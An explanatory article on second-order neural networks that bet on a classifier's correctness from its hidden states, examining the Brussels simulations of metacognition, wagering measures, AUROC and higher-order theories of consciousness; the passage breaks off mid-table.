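# Second-order networks that judge a first network's internal states, and whether they amount to artificial metacognition

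## What a second-order network is

A second-order network is a neural network that takes the internal activity of another neural network as input and outputs a judgement about that network. The network being judged, called the first-order network, does an ordinary task such as naming a handwritten digit. The judgement is most often a bet on whether the first-order network's answer is right. Axel Cleeremans, Bert Timmermans and Antoine Pasquali built such pairs at the Université Libre de Bruxelles to sketch how awareness might work, and described them in *Consciousness and metarepresentation* (2007). Machine-learning engineers arrived at nearly the same device because they wanted to predict when a classifier was about to make a mistake. Psychologists use the word metacognition for a person's ability to recognise when their own thinking has gone well. It is disputed whether a trained pair of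 networks has anything that deserves the word.

### A classifier and its observer

Take a small classifier of handwritten digits. Its input x is a list of pixel brightnesses. The inner layers turn x into a hidden state h(x), the pattern of activation over the inner units, which is just another list of numbers, say a hundred of them. A last layer turns h(x) into ten output scores, one per digit. These scores can be any size, negative ones included, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score s and divides by the sum over all the classes:

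p(k) = e^s(k) / (e^s(1) + e^s(2) + … + e^s(10))

Suppose the classifier had only three digits to choose from and gave "3" a score of 2, "8" a score of 1 and "5" a score of 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier answers "3". The 0.67 looks like a confidence score, and the classifier produces it without a second network.

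The second-order network is a further trained function, g, which takes the hidden state and returns a number c between 0 and 1:

c = g(h(x))

To train g, an engineer runs the classifier on images whose digits are known, stores the hidden state for each image, and labels it 1 if the classifier's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A learning algorithm then adjusts the weights of g so that c is high for hidden states labeled 1 and low for those labeled 0. Some systems keep the classifier frozen during this training, while others train both networks at once.

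A network that reads only the image, c = k(x), differs from g even if it is trained on the same labels. It can learn that the classifier tends to get smudged images wrong. But suppose the engineer retrains the classifier from a new random start, and it now confuses 4 with 9 instead of 1 with 7. The output of k stays the same for every image, because k takes no input from the classifier. The output of g changes because h(x) changes, although g would need retraining before its new outputs were useful. Since h(x) depends only on x and the classifier's fixed weights, g has no information about the image that k lacks, and a large enough k could learn to imitate the classifier and g together. The difference is that only g uses the classifier's internal states to judge the image.

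### Bets, confidence and AUROC

A first-order question is about the world, such as "Which digit is it?", while a second-order question is about the answer, such as "Is my answer right?" Psychologists call performance on these questions Type 1 and Type 2 performance, and a person can do well on one type but poorly on the other. Patients with blindsight, who have lost part of their primary visual cortex, guess well above chance at what is in the blind region of their visual field while reporting that they see nothing there. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) therefore treats a correlation between the two kinds of performance as a key signature of conscious awareness.

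Post-decision wagering is one way to address the second-order question. As Persaud (2009) defines it in *Post-decision wagering*, a person makes a decision and then bets on it, winning the stake if the decision was correct and losing it if not. An advantageous wager is a high bet on a correct answer or a low bet on a wrong one. If someone answers well above chance but is just as likely to bet high on a wrong answer as on a right one, researchers usually infer that the knowledge behind the answers was unconscious.

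With a stake of s and a probability p of being right, the expected winnings are ps − (1 − p)s, or (2p − 1)s, which is positive whenever p is above one half. A player who wants to maximise winnings should therefore bet high even when only 60 per cent sure. A player who bets low at that point may know the odds but dislike losing.

As a toy example of the scoring, here are six answers from a digit classifier, each with the confidence c that a second-order network assigned to it.

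| Image | True digit | Answer | Right? | Confidence c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | yes | 0.95 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | yes | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | no | 0.80 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | yes | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | yes | 0.60 |
| 6 | 9 | 4 | no | 0.40 |

Turning these scores into wagers requires a cut-off. If the network bets high on anything above 0.75, images 1, 2 and 6 get advantageous wagers, three out of six. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 raises the count to five, though the scores have not changed. Betting high every time, regardless of c, gets four, because four of the answers are right. A percentage of advantageous wagers therefore means little unless one knows how often the first-order network is right and how often the second-order network bets high.

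Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, distinguish bias, the general tendency to express high confidence, from sensitivity, which is how well confidence tells right answers from wrong ones. Engineers most often measure sensitivity with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots, for every possible confidence cut-off, the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

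The table has four right answers and two wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The wrong answer at 0.80 ranks below images 1 and 2 but above images 4 and 5, so two of its four pairs are in the proper order. The wrong answer at 0.40 ranks below all four right ones, which brings the total to six pairs out of eight, an AUROC of 0.75. Ties count as half, so a network with the same c for every image gets 0.5, which is chance, and a perfect ordering gets 1. The calculation uses no cut-off, and bias does not affect the result.

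AUROC does not measure whether confidence is too high or too low overall. Fleming and Lau imagine a subject who gives 90 per cent confidence to every correct answer and 80 per cent to every error, but is right only 60 per cent of the time. The AUROC is 1 because every correct answer gets more confidence than every error, yet average confidence is 86 per cent, far above the subject's accuracy. AUROC also tends to rise when the first-order task gets easier, so two second-order networks attached to classifiers of different accuracy may get different AUROCs for reasons unrelated to the second-order networks. Fleming and Lau prefer to express the sensitivity of the confidence ratings as a fraction of the sensitivity shown in the task itself. A value of 0.7 would mean that 30 per cent of the evidence available for the decision was lost before the confidence judgement.

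On Fleming and Lau's account, confidence should be useless when first-order answers are at chance, since the correct ones are flukes. But Timmermans, Schilbach and colleagues (2012), in *Higher order thoughts in action*, point to an artificial grammar experiment in which people sorted letter strings at chance level and still judged better than chance which of their decisions were correct. Timmermans and colleagues conclude that a strictly hierarchical model, in which the second level works only on what the first level has processed, cannot produce this result, and that the second level needs some separate channel. That seems right if the first level passes up a single signal strength. A hidden state of a hundred numbers, however, may carry information that the output layer throws away, and a g that reads h(x) could in principle use it.

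### Why consciousness researchers care

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, by Peter Carruthers and Rocco Gennaro, describes a conscious mental state as one "whose subject is, in some way, aware of being in it". Higher-order theories explain this awareness as the subject's representation of itself as being in the state. They are motivated by the fact that the same kind of state seems to occur both with and without consciousness. A driver lost in a daydream must still be seeing the road, or the car would crash, and a blindsight patient takes in some information about an object in the blind field. Higher-order theorists say these unconscious states lack the further representation that conscious ones have. Some think this representation is like a perception, and others think it is a thought, which is itself conscious only during deliberate introspection.

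Put that way, the theory almost describes a network architecture, which is what drew Cleeremans and colleagues in Brussels to it. They start from a network that Geoffrey Hinton described in 1986. It learned to complete statements such as "Maria is the wife of Roberto" about an English family and an Italian one. Under some conditions, its hidden units came to track nationality, which no input unit encoded. But the network could use this information only to complete the statements. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith described such knowledge as being in the network, but not for the network. Adding a second network that takes the first one's hidden units as input is about the simplest way to put that knowledge to another use. The second network's internal states are then metarepresentations in a limited sense, because they represent other representations.

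Building such a pair does not show that anything is conscious, and the researchers who built the early ones said so. Cleeremans and colleagues set two further conditions for consciousness: the system must have learned about its representations by itself, over the course of its development, and it must care what happens to it. They wrote that no artificial system at the time could meet these conditions. In *Know thyself*, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) present their mechanism as a basic principle of metacognition and state that they are not claiming it is sufficient, or even necessary, for awareness.

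Philosophers doubt more generally that representing a state can make it conscious, since thinking about a rock does not make the rock conscious. The standard reply is that only mental states can become conscious this way, and a rock is not one. This reply is harder to apply to artificial networks, because it is quite unclear whether a digit classifier's hidden state is a mental state, as a perception is, or no more mental than a rock. Critics also say that one can easily conceive of a creature with all the right higher-order representations and no experience. Defenders answer that an explanation can be good even if we can conceive of it failing, and the argument has more or less stalled there.

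*Meta-representations as representations of processes* (2025) reserves the word metarepresentation for a representation of the computation itself, built for instance from a network's weights or from the joint distribution of its inputs and outputs. g does not meet that standard, because it receives only the state that the computation produced for one image.

Persaud and two colleagues presented wagering in 2007 as a direct measure of awareness. Anil Seth disputed this in *Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness* (2008). Fleming and Lau add the example of a person who vividly hallucinates a target and so answers wrongly with high confidence. The experimenter records poor metacognitive sensitivity, even though the person is having a conscious experience. If sensitivity is such a loose guide to experience in people, a high AUROC from a pair of networks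 is evidence only of sensitivity.

### Four questions for any such system

Two systems with similar wiring can still differ in nearly everything relevant to metacognition: what the second-order network takes as input, what its training target is, who supplies the training labels, and what uses its output.

The g described above takes its input from a single hidden layer. In two of their three simulations, Pasquali and colleagues instead gave the second-order network the difference between the first network's input and its output. In the general scheme of Timmermans and colleagues, the second-order network receives the entire first-order network as input.

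The training target, the quantity that the second-order network learns to output, determines what the output is about, whatever the designers call it. The target is commonly whether the first network's answer was right. Some engineers instead use the probability that the classifier gave to the correct digit, and one of the 2007 networks learned to reproduce the first network's complete state.

A label of "right" or "wrong" has to come from somebody who already knows the digit, usually an experimenter with an answer key. This doesn't matter to an engineer, but it is a serious problem for anyone who holds, with Cleeremans and colleagues, that a conscious system must have learned about itself by itself.

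In the simplest case, c appears only in the researcher's results. An engineer might instead send every image with a low c to a human reader. The early models had no path from the second-order network back to the first, which Timmermans and colleagues list among their models' substantial limitations.

Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025), in *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*, give a similar list for brains. They argue that a full explanation of a confidence report has to specify the inputs, the function that operates on them, the dimensions of the resulting representation, and the policy that turns it into a report. Nearly all the research so far has addressed only the function. Their list does not include labels, the correct answers that an experimenter supplies to most second-order networks but not to brains.

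The same questions apply to a reality monitor, a mechanism that judges whether a sensory state reflects the world now, was generated from within, or is noise. Timmermans and colleagues remark that their two-network architecture would in principle be enough to tell a hallucination from a true perception. In their simulations, however, they trained it on right and wrong answers, labels that do not separate the two. A classifier can misread a digit that is really on the page, so a low c does not establish whether the hidden state came from a page at all.

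## The digit-reading networks of 2007

In Hinton's family-tree network, every person and every relationship has its own input unit, so the inputs for Maria and Victoria have nothing in common. Hidden units still came to respond to nationality, sex or age, because the hidden layer learns to group people by the statements they occur in, and members of one family occur in statements about each other. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith described this kind of knowledge as in the system but not for it, meaning that other processes can use the whole procedure for producing an answer, but not the knowledge embedded in it. Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues take up this point in *Learning to be conscious*.

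Cleeremans and colleagues propose that, to access its own representations, such a network would need to be able to do something with them, as well as with things in the world. They borrow Karmiloff-Smith's term representational redescription for the process by which a system describes to itself, in a new form, what it already knows. The minimal version they propose is a second network that takes both the first-order network's input and its hidden state. Their simulations use a simpler version in which the second-order network receives only the hidden state, and this difference matters for the main objection to the approach.

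### Copying a network from five hidden units

In the first simulation, the first-order network has 20 input units that encode the shape of a digit, 5 hidden units, and 10 output units, one per digit. After each digit, the program copies the activations of the 5 hidden units onto the 5 input units of the second-order network. The second-order network has a hidden layer, with 10 units in one version and 5 in another, and 35 output units, one for each unit in the first-order network. It is trained to reproduce the states of those 35 units, so nobody has to supply labels.

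Cleeremans and colleagues trained five pairs of networks in each version for 1,000 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the ten digits. They plotted each network's output error as a proportion of its error before training, so every curve starts at 1. The first-order network learned faster at first. After 50 to 100 epochs, the second-order network's relative error in reconstructing the whole first-order network fell below the first-order network's relative error in naming digits. The gap then narrowed, and in the version with 5 hidden units the first-order network eventually had the lower relative error again.

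The 2007 paper argues that the hidden patterns settle down while the first-order network's error is still around 40 per cent of its starting value. From then on, a second network can use those patterns to extract information about the first network's overall state. According to the paper, this information is not available to the first-order network itself. For awareness, this would mean that some of what the network has learned could become a target of higher-order representation fairly early in learning.

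The overtaking is less impressive than it sounds. It compares errors on two different tasks, each on a scale set by its own starting point. The copying task is also easier than 35 outputs suggest:

- Five of the targets are the very numbers that the second-order network has just received.
- Ten more are the first-order network's outputs, which that network computes from the same five numbers through a single layer of weights.
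- The other twenty are the input pattern of one of ten digits, and the second-order network can learn to fill these in once the ten hidden patterns are distinct.

A wrong answer from the first-order network doesn't count against the second-order network. If the first-order network sees a 1 and answers "7", the second-order network succeeds by reproducing the "7". The curves are decent evidence that the hidden states become stable and distinct while many answers are still poor, but they don't show the second-order network judging those answers.

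### Betting on the answer

Unlike the first simulation, the second asks the second-order network for a judgement. The first-order network now has 7 input units, which encode digit shapes as on a digital watch, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs. Its hidden units feed another 100 hidden units in the second-order network, which has two outputs, a high wager and a low one. The second-order network is trained to wager high when the first-order network names the digit correctly and low when it does not. This time the labels have to come from someone who knows the correct answers. Cleeremans and colleagues took the wager from human experiments that Persaud and two colleagues had published earlier that year. Cleeremans's group knew of Seth's criticism, but held that wagering at least reflects how sensitive an agent is to its own internal states.

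Both networks learned at the same time, over 200 epochs, and the published curves average ten pairs of networks. The two conditions differed only in the second-order network's learning rate, the factor that scales each change to its weights. A rate of 0.1 represented high awareness, and a rate of 10^-7, a million times smaller, represented low awareness. If an epoch again means ten digits, 200 epochs give 2,000 updates, which at the lower rate leave the weights almost unchanged. The low-awareness network therefore has the same access to the hidden units but learns almost nothing about them.

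In both conditions the wagering error rose for the first 40 epochs. Only after that did the wagers begin to improve.

The reason is the first-order network's accuracy. It starts by guessing among ten digits and is right about 10 per cent of the time, so a second-order network that always bets low makes an advantageous wager about 90 per cent of the time. As the first-order network improves, fewer of those low bets are advantageous. If a is the share of right answers, always betting low scores 1 − a and always betting high scores a.

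| First-order accuracy | Always bet low | Always bet high |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 30% | 70% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 30% | 70% |
| 95% | 5% | 95% |

If a second-order network uses the better of these two policies at each stage, its score will fall to 50 per cent and then climb again. The score is lowest when the first-order network is right half the time, which in the simulation was near epoch 40. Cleeremans and colleagues examined the bets and found that, consistent with this pattern, the second-order networks mostly bet low in the early epochs and high later.

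They call epoch 40 the network's "most doubtful moment" and suggest that it may be the point where the network gives up its safe strategy and starts exploring the hidden states for a criterion that separates right answers from wrong ones. That may be right, but the curve would look much the same without any exploring. To switch from low to high, a second-order network needs only to register that most of the recent answers have been right, which it can do by adjusting the constants added to its two output units, without using any of the 100 hidden units. The low-awareness condition supports this simpler explanation, since the error rose there too, in a network that had barely learned anything.

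### What a constant bet would score

The authors put chance at 50 per cent, on the ground that a wager is as likely to be good as bad. That is true only when the first-order network is right half the time. Suppose that a second-order network bets high on a share q of the answers without regard to the hidden state. Its expected share of advantageous wagers is

aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

When a is 0.5, this comes to 0.5 whatever q is. Near epoch 40, then, no mixture of blind bets can beat 50 per cent, and a score above that would have been good evidence that the second-order network was telling right answers from wrong ones by their hidden states. The score reported for that epoch is chance. (The argument is exact for a single pair of networks, and the published curves average ten.)

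Later in training, a high wagering score is weak evidence that the second-order network can tell the first-order network's correct answers from its errors. Once the first-order network is 95 per cent accurate, a second-order network that always bets high gets 95 per cent advantageous wagers with an AUROC of only 0.5. Cleeremans and colleagues report no comparison with a constant bet. Making that comparison would mean checking whether the share of advantageous wagers exceeded the first-order network's accuracy at any epoch after the fortieth.

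Even that test could miss a second-order network that does read hidden states. If 190 of 200 answers are right, always betting high makes 190 advantageous wagers, or 95 per cent. A second-order network that bets low on 8 of the 10 errors and on 12 of the right answers makes 178 + 8 = 186, or 93 per cent. It scores lower than always betting high, even though its AUROC is about 0.87. The percentage of advantageous wagers penalises caution at a stage when few answers are wrong. Reporting high bets separately for right and wrong answers would have avoided the problem.

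A watch display has only ten digit shapes, so unless the inputs are noisy, the hidden layer can take only ten states at any given point in training. A second-order network could then score well by learning which digits the first-order network currently gets wrong and betting low on, say, every 8. A network given the seven segments instead of the hidden units could learn the same thing from the same labels. The simulation therefore shows that one can attach a wagering network to another network's hidden units and train it, and that the wagers improve late in training, but it does not establish that the improvement came from reading those units.

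### The radical plasticity thesis

Cleeremans and colleagues offered the simulations as a first step towards a much larger claim, the radical plasticity thesis. They propose that a system has conscious experience if and only if it has learned about its own representations of the world. On this view, consciousness is "the brain's theory about itself", and the brain acquires that theory unconsciously, by the same kind of learning that gives it knowledge of the world. Their example is the feeling of intention. Activity in the supplementary motor area, a region involved in preparing movements, regularly comes before activity in the primary motor cortex. A brain that has learned this pattern can use the earlier activity to anticipate the later activity, and on their account the person experiences that anticipation as an intention to move.

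Learning matters in a second way too. Cleeremans (2008), in *Consciousness*, argues that a representation becomes available to consciousness to the degree that it is strong, stable in time and distinct from its neighbours, and that these qualities take time to develop. He lists four ways in which knowledge can stay implicit:

- It may exist only in connection weights, which can never be directly available to awareness.
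- It may produce activity that is too weak.
- It may produce strong activity that no metarepresentation has picked up.
- It may be so strong that it drives behaviour without control, as in a well-practised skill, although attention can still make it conscious.

The copying simulation illustrates the weak case because a second network cannot use the hidden patterns until they stabilise. The low-awareness wagering network corresponds to strong activity without a useful metarepresentation.

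Read literally, the "if and only if" could be satisfied by the copying simulation, because its second-order network has learned about representations and the two networks could be counted as a single system. The two further conditions, that the system be self-taught and that it care what happens to it, rule this out. Caring here means that its behaviour is rooted in emotional motives such as surviving, mating or finding food. According to the paper, a camera pointed at a red patch has no experience of red, partly because colours do nothing to it. A camera that kept a record of the colours it met, and came to like some more than others, would be a first step towards such experience.

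Cleeremans (2011) later added the caring condition to the thesis itself, which now requires that the representations have acquired value for the system. He imagines a talking thermostat that constantly announces the temperature and its own decisions. In his view, these reports would not make the thermostat conscious, because they are just one more process added to a switch. If it learned to prefer some temperatures over others, that would go some way towards making it conscious.

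The copying simulation comes closer to meeting the first condition than the wagering one. The copying network gets its targets from the first-order network's activity, so no experimenter marks its answers right or wrong, although an experimenter did connect the two networks and label the digits for the first-order one. The wagering network depends on an answer key throughout. Neither simulation comes close to meeting the second condition. A person who bets badly loses money, but a bad wager here only changes some weights.

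It is hard to judge how much can be concluded from the caring condition. Cleeremans acknowledges that he rests part of the case on intuition. It seems to him that thermostats, cameras and carnivorous plants have no experiences. He grants that one can imagine an agent with memories and emotional values that still feels nothing. He replies that such an agent would be a mere simulation, and that any real agent driven by motives it had developed itself would have experiences much like ours. He offers little further argument for this claim.

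### Whether re-encoding is enough

A higher-order representation is about a first-order representation, and Peters and Azimi Asrari still cite the 2007 paper for that definition. But the second-order network's activity could equally be about the digit, so one can ask what makes it about the hidden state.

Cleeremans and colleagues raise a version of this worry themselves, asking why adding another representation should help if no representation is conscious on its own account. They answer that metarepresentations inform the agent about its own internal states, and so let it develop an understanding of its own workings. This answer assumes that the added activity is about the internal state, which a sceptic would dispute.

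Kanai and Fujisawa (2024), in *Toward a universal theory of consciousness*, point out that if any transformation y = f(x) of a representation x counts as a metarepresentation of x, then each layer of an ordinary deep network is a metarepresentation of the layer before it. A theory that ties consciousness to metarepresentation would then attribute consciousness to nearly everything. In the 2007 networks, the first-order network turns the digit x into a hidden state h(x), and the second-order network turns that into a new pattern r(h(x)). Because this pattern is still a function of x, it could be just another encoding of the digit. Kanai and Fujisawa argue that treating confidence as the sign of metarepresentation doesn't solve the problem, because a softmax over the output layer already yields a confidence, and most image classifiers would then qualify.

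Cleeremans conceded much of this in 2011. "Mere redescription probably does not cut it", he wrote, since even a simple feedforward network redescribes its input at every layer. He added that the redescription must take place outside the chain of causes that runs from the input to the first-order response. The 2007 pairs meet this requirement, because removing the second-order network would leave every digit answer unchanged, which is not true of a middle layer in an ordinary classifier. But nothing in the pair uses the wager. The hidden knowledge reaches only one more process, so it is hard to call it knowledge for the system. *Learning to be conscious*, a later paper by Cleeremans and co-authors, no longer insists on independence and leaves open how much of it metarepresentation needs.

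They also answer the objection more directly. If neuron B responds to the activity of neuron A, then B represents A in the modest sense that it indicates what A is doing, but the same is true of every layer in a network. Representing the relation between A and B requires a third neuron, C, and only C's activity makes that relation available to other systems. The 2007 wiring does not meet this standard, because the second-order network receives the activity of the hidden units without the inputs that caused it. The copying simulation comes closer than the wagering one because its targets include the first-order network's input and output as well as its hidden state, so its weights have to capture something of how these are related.

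Ryota Kanai, Ryota Takatsuki and Ippei Fujisawa take the idea further in *Meta-representations as representations of processes*, counting only a representation of the computation itself as a metarepresentation. To demonstrate this, they built "meta-networks", which take another network's weights as input. They first trained hundreds of small networks on each of 41 collections of pictures or sounds. Each small network compressed patches of 256 numbers, cut from an image or a spectrogram, into 16. A meta-network then learned to compress the 4,096 weights of such a network into 16 numbers, and they tested whether a simple classifier could identify from those 16 numbers what the small network had been trained on.

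With the meta-network, the classifier distinguished picture networks from sound networks in all 4,100 test cases, including networks trained on collections not used to train the meta-network. Working from the raw weights, the same classifier labelled every network visual, so it was right half the time. It identified which of twenty collections a network had been trained on in 25.4 per cent of cases with the meta-network and 7.85 per cent without it. The reported chance level of 10 per cent is correct if the network is already known to be visual or auditory; otherwise, chance is 5 per cent.

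This does change what the second network's output is about. A summary of weights describes how a network transforms its inputs, rather than any particular digit or sound. But the meta-network receives no information about the current input or the activity that input produces, so it could not bet on a single answer. Kanai and colleagues left out activations to isolate the information in the weights alone, and they say a fuller model would need both.

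They also disagree with Cleeremans, who holds that knowledge in connection weights can never be directly available to awareness, because their metarepresentations consist entirely of such knowledge. They admit that distant brain regions have no access to one another's synaptic weights, but suggest that one region could learn what another does by receiving the other's inputs and outputs together. The Brussels group's 2010 simulations, which compared a first-order network's input with its output, had already come close to this.

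## The 2010 simulations of blindsight, grammar learning and gambling

In 2010, Pasquali and colleagues built three kinds of network pair, one for each of three experiments that Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey had published in 2007. In each experiment, people chose well above chance but often failed to bet high on correct choices, and the experimenters concluded that these people did not know they were right. The simulations reproduce this broad pattern, but in two of them the second-order network never receives the activity of the first network's hidden units. The published figures for blindsight also suggest that the simulated networks bet badly for a different reason than the patient did.

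### Choosing well and betting badly

The patient, GY, has extensive damage to his left primary visual cortex. He had to locate a stimulus and then place a bet of 1 or 2 on his answer. When the stimuli were below his threshold for awareness, he located 74 per cent of them correctly but bet high on only 18 per cent of trials. When they were above it, he located 90 per cent correctly and bet high on 74 per cent of trials.

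In the grammar experiment, volunteers memorised strings of letters such as TSXVPP. The experimenters then told them that the strings followed a set of rules, without saying what the rules were, and asked them to judge whether new strings followed the same rules. They judged 80.5 per cent correctly but bet high on fewer than half of their correct answers. Once the experimenters explained the rules, the bets improved. Knowing the rules also improved the volunteers' judgements of the strings, so the experimenters showed each string more briefly to hold accuracy down.

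The gambling experiment used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks. Some decks pay little but yield a net gain over time, while others pay more but carry penalties that exceed the winnings. Players bet on each card before turning it over, and they usually moved to the better decks long before they started betting well. This gap shrank when experimenters repeatedly asked questions such as how much a player expected to win on average from ten cards of deck 1. The questions changed the bets but not the choice of decks. Persaud takes this as a warning that a question can change the state of mind under study. In *Betting on Consciousness*, Koch recommends wagering for much the same reason, since a bet does not force people to examine their own consciousness.

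### A second network that reads errors

In the blindsight and grammar learning simulations, the first-order network is an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input at its output. The second-order network takes its input from a comparator, a layer that computes the difference between each output unit and the matching input unit. The gambling simulation uses neither an autoencoder nor a comparator.

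| | Blindsight | Grammar learning | Gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order network | autoencoder | autoencoder | chooses one of four decks |
| Second-order network reads | comparator | comparator | hidden units |
| It learns to wager | while the first network learns the patterns | beforehand, on random patterns | during the game |
| High wager is right when | the answer is correct | output matches input (in pre-training) | the card wins |
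| Low awareness comes from | noisier input | shorter first-order training | slower second-order learning |

Write x(i) for the activity of input unit i and y(i) for the output unit that should reproduce it. The comparator computes

d(i) = x(i) − y(i)

through fixed connections, so nothing has to learn this step. The wager then depends on a weighted sum of the differences:

S = v(1)d(1) + v(2)d(2) + … + v(n)d(n) + b

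Training sets the weights v and the constant b. Pasquali and colleagues use one output unit for a high wager and another for a low one, and the more active unit determines the bet. This is equivalent to betting high whenever a single sum of this kind is above zero.

Suppose a stimulus appears at the second of three possible positions, giving the input (0.1, 0.9, 0.1). A well-trained autoencoder might output (0.1, 0.8, 0.2). The most active output unit is at position 2, so the answer is correct, and the differences between input and output are small, at (0, 0.1, −0.1). A worse reproduction, (0.1, 0.3, 0.7), gives the wrong answer, position 3, and larger differences, at (0, 0.6, −0.6). The second-order network has to learn that larger differences call for a low bet.

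It cannot learn this for every error. If the stimulus is at position 3 and the network answers 2 in the same way, the differences are (0, −0.6, 0.6), the reverse of before. Whatever the weights, if one of these errors lowers S, the other raises it by the same amount, so at least one of them scores no lower than a perfect reproduction. A comparator that passed on the size of each difference without its sign would avoid the problem, but Pasquali and colleagues describe the errors as signed. This may be one reason even their "aware" networks bet only moderately well.

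The comparator also changes what the second-order network judges. Timmermans and colleagues call the gambling design a "hidden unit-reader" and say that the comparator reads the hidden representations indirectly, because the hidden pattern produces the output. That is true, but an outside observer could compute the same differences from the first network's input and output alone. On a strict reading, then, only the gambling simulation has a second-order network that takes the first network's internal activity as input.

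### Blindsight as added noise

Pasquali and colleagues trained 15 network pairs to tell stimulus positions apart and to bet on their answers at the same time. They then tested the pairs on the training patterns, either clean or with extra noise. Clean patterns represented stimuli above GY's threshold, and noisy ones represented stimuli below it.

They could have modelled the lesion by cutting the connections between the two networks, but they thought this would be uninteresting because bets would obviously stop tracking accuracy. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* reports a lesion of roughly this kind, with the expected result. Removing the agent's self-model left its task accuracy largely unchanged, made its confidence constant and reduced its AUROC to chance. Adding noise is the more interesting test because the second-order network stays intact but receives a worse signal.

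The table gives the percentage of trials in each category for GY and for the networks. The odds ratios in the last column were calculated from those published percentages.

| | High bet, right | High bet, wrong | Low bet, right | Low bet, wrong | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GY, below threshold | 12 | 6 | 62 | 20 | 0.65 |
| Networks, noisy input | 29 | 2 | 49.5 | 19.5 | 5.7 |
| GY, above threshold | 72 | 2 | 18 | 8 | 16 |
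| Networks, clean input | 50.5 | 4.5 | 29.5 | 15.5 | 5.9 |

The networks with noisy input bet about nine points better than chance. They were right on 78.5 per cent of trials and bet high on 31 per cent. Bets made at that rate without regard to the answer would be advantageous on 0.785 × 0.31 + 0.215 × 0.69, or 39 per cent, of trials. The networks' bets were advantageous on 48.5 per cent (29 per cent were high bets on right answers and 19.5 per cent were low bets on wrong ones). Pasquali and colleagues said the networks bet at chance because they compared this figure with 50 per cent, which is the wrong baseline here, as it was for the 2007 networks. The same calculation gives a baseline of 35 per cent for GY, who scored 32.

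The difference is clearer from how often the networks bet high after right and wrong answers. With noisy input, they bet high after 37 per cent of right answers and 9 per cent of wrong ones. With clean input, the figures are 63 and 22.5 per cent. Both rates are higher, as one would expect if clean input mainly made the networks bet high more readily.

An odds ratio separates that readiness to bet high from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. With noisy input (the "unaware" condition), the networks' odds of a high bet are 29 to 49.5 (0.586) after a right answer and 2 to 19.5 (0.103) after a wrong one, which gives a ratio of 5.7. A ratio of 1 would mean that the bets were unrelated to accuracy. The networks' ratio is almost the same in the "aware" condition, at 5.9, while GY's is 0.65 in the "unaware" condition and 16 in the "aware" one. In the "unaware" condition, the networks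 bet more cautiously but still bet high more readily after right answers, whereas GY's bets lost their connection with his accuracy.

GY's ratios are imprecise because some of the numbers behind them are small. Above threshold, only 2 per cent of trials combined a wrong answer with a high bet. If that had been 1 or 3 per cent, with the number of errors unchanged, the ratio would have been 36 or about 9. If the percentages came from exactly 100 trials, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 0.2 to 1.9 below threshold and from about 3 to 82 above it. The clean networks' ratio of 5.9 falls inside GY's interval for strong stimuli, but the noisy networks' 5.7 is far above his interval for weak stimuli, the blindsight condition that the simulation was meant to model.

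### Sensitivity or caution?

Timmermans and colleagues reached much the same conclusion in 2012, when they reran the simulation and tested the networks after each of 150 training blocks. They used signal detection measures, which separate a network's sensitivity from its criterion, or readiness to bet high. The networks spent about the first 30 blocks learning to detect anything at all. By the end of that period, the second-order network's sensitivity and readiness to bet high had both peaked. Sensitivity then settled at a more moderate level. When the noise increased for the blindsight test, sensitivity remained, but the criterion became highly conservative.

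They acknowledge that this differs from the 2007 data, which suggest a loss of sensitivity. To defend the model, they cite Morten Overgaard and colleagues, who argued that the apparent loss comes from offering people only two responses. On their account, more graded scales show that blindsight patients are sensitive to their own accuracy but very reluctant to report seeing anything.

A later experiment on GY makes that harder to accept as the full explanation. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) describes how Persaud and co-workers retested GY in 2011 with much weaker stimuli in his normal field than in his blind one. GY could bet money on his answer or on a 50:50 coin flip. He bet on his answer about equally often in the two fields, at 66 and 69 per cent, so caution does not explain the difference between them. But his bets followed his accuracy less closely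 in the blind field, where the correlation was 0.30, than in the normal field, where it was 0.52.

That is still far from no correlation. In the 2007 figures, the equivalent correlation is −0.08 below threshold and 0.41 above it. In the simulation, it is 0.25 with noisy input and 0.33 with clean input. Unlike the odds ratio, this measure depends partly on how often the bets are high. The retest therefore partly supports the model, since GY's bets on blind-field answers carried some information about whether he was right. But it also counts against the model, because sensitivity fell while willingness to bet did not.

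### Grammar learning and practice on random patterns

In the blindsight simulation, the second-order network learns to bet on the same patterns it is later tested on. People can bet on an unfamiliar task without first learning how to bet on it, and Pasquali and colleagues wanted the grammar networks to do the same.

Pasquali and colleagues first trained both networks on random patterns. The first-order network was learning for only half of these patterns, which presumably gave the second-order network good and bad reproductions to compare. The second-order network had to bet high when the first-order network's input and output matched and low when they did not. They then reset the first-order network to its initial weights and froze the second-order network for the rest of the simulation. The first-order network received strings from the grammar only after that.

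This arrangement needs no external labels to train the bets, because an autoencoder's correct output is its input, and the network already contains both. In that respect it is closer than the 2007 wagering network to the self-taught system that Cleeremans and colleagues had asked for. But the training target nearly restates what the second-order network receives. The comparator supplies the differences between the autoencoder's input and output, and the target is whether those differences are large enough to change the answer.

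Pasquali and colleagues trained the first-order networks in one set of 15 pairs on three blocks of strings to model implicit knowledge, and those in another set on twelve blocks to model explicit knowledge. Persaud, McLeod and Cowey had told their volunteers the rules. Pasquali and colleagues could not do this with a network, so they used extra training instead.

| | High bet, right | High bet, wrong | Low bet, right | Low bet, wrong | Odds ratio |
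|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, implicit | 36 | 6.5 | 44.5 | 13 | 1.6 |
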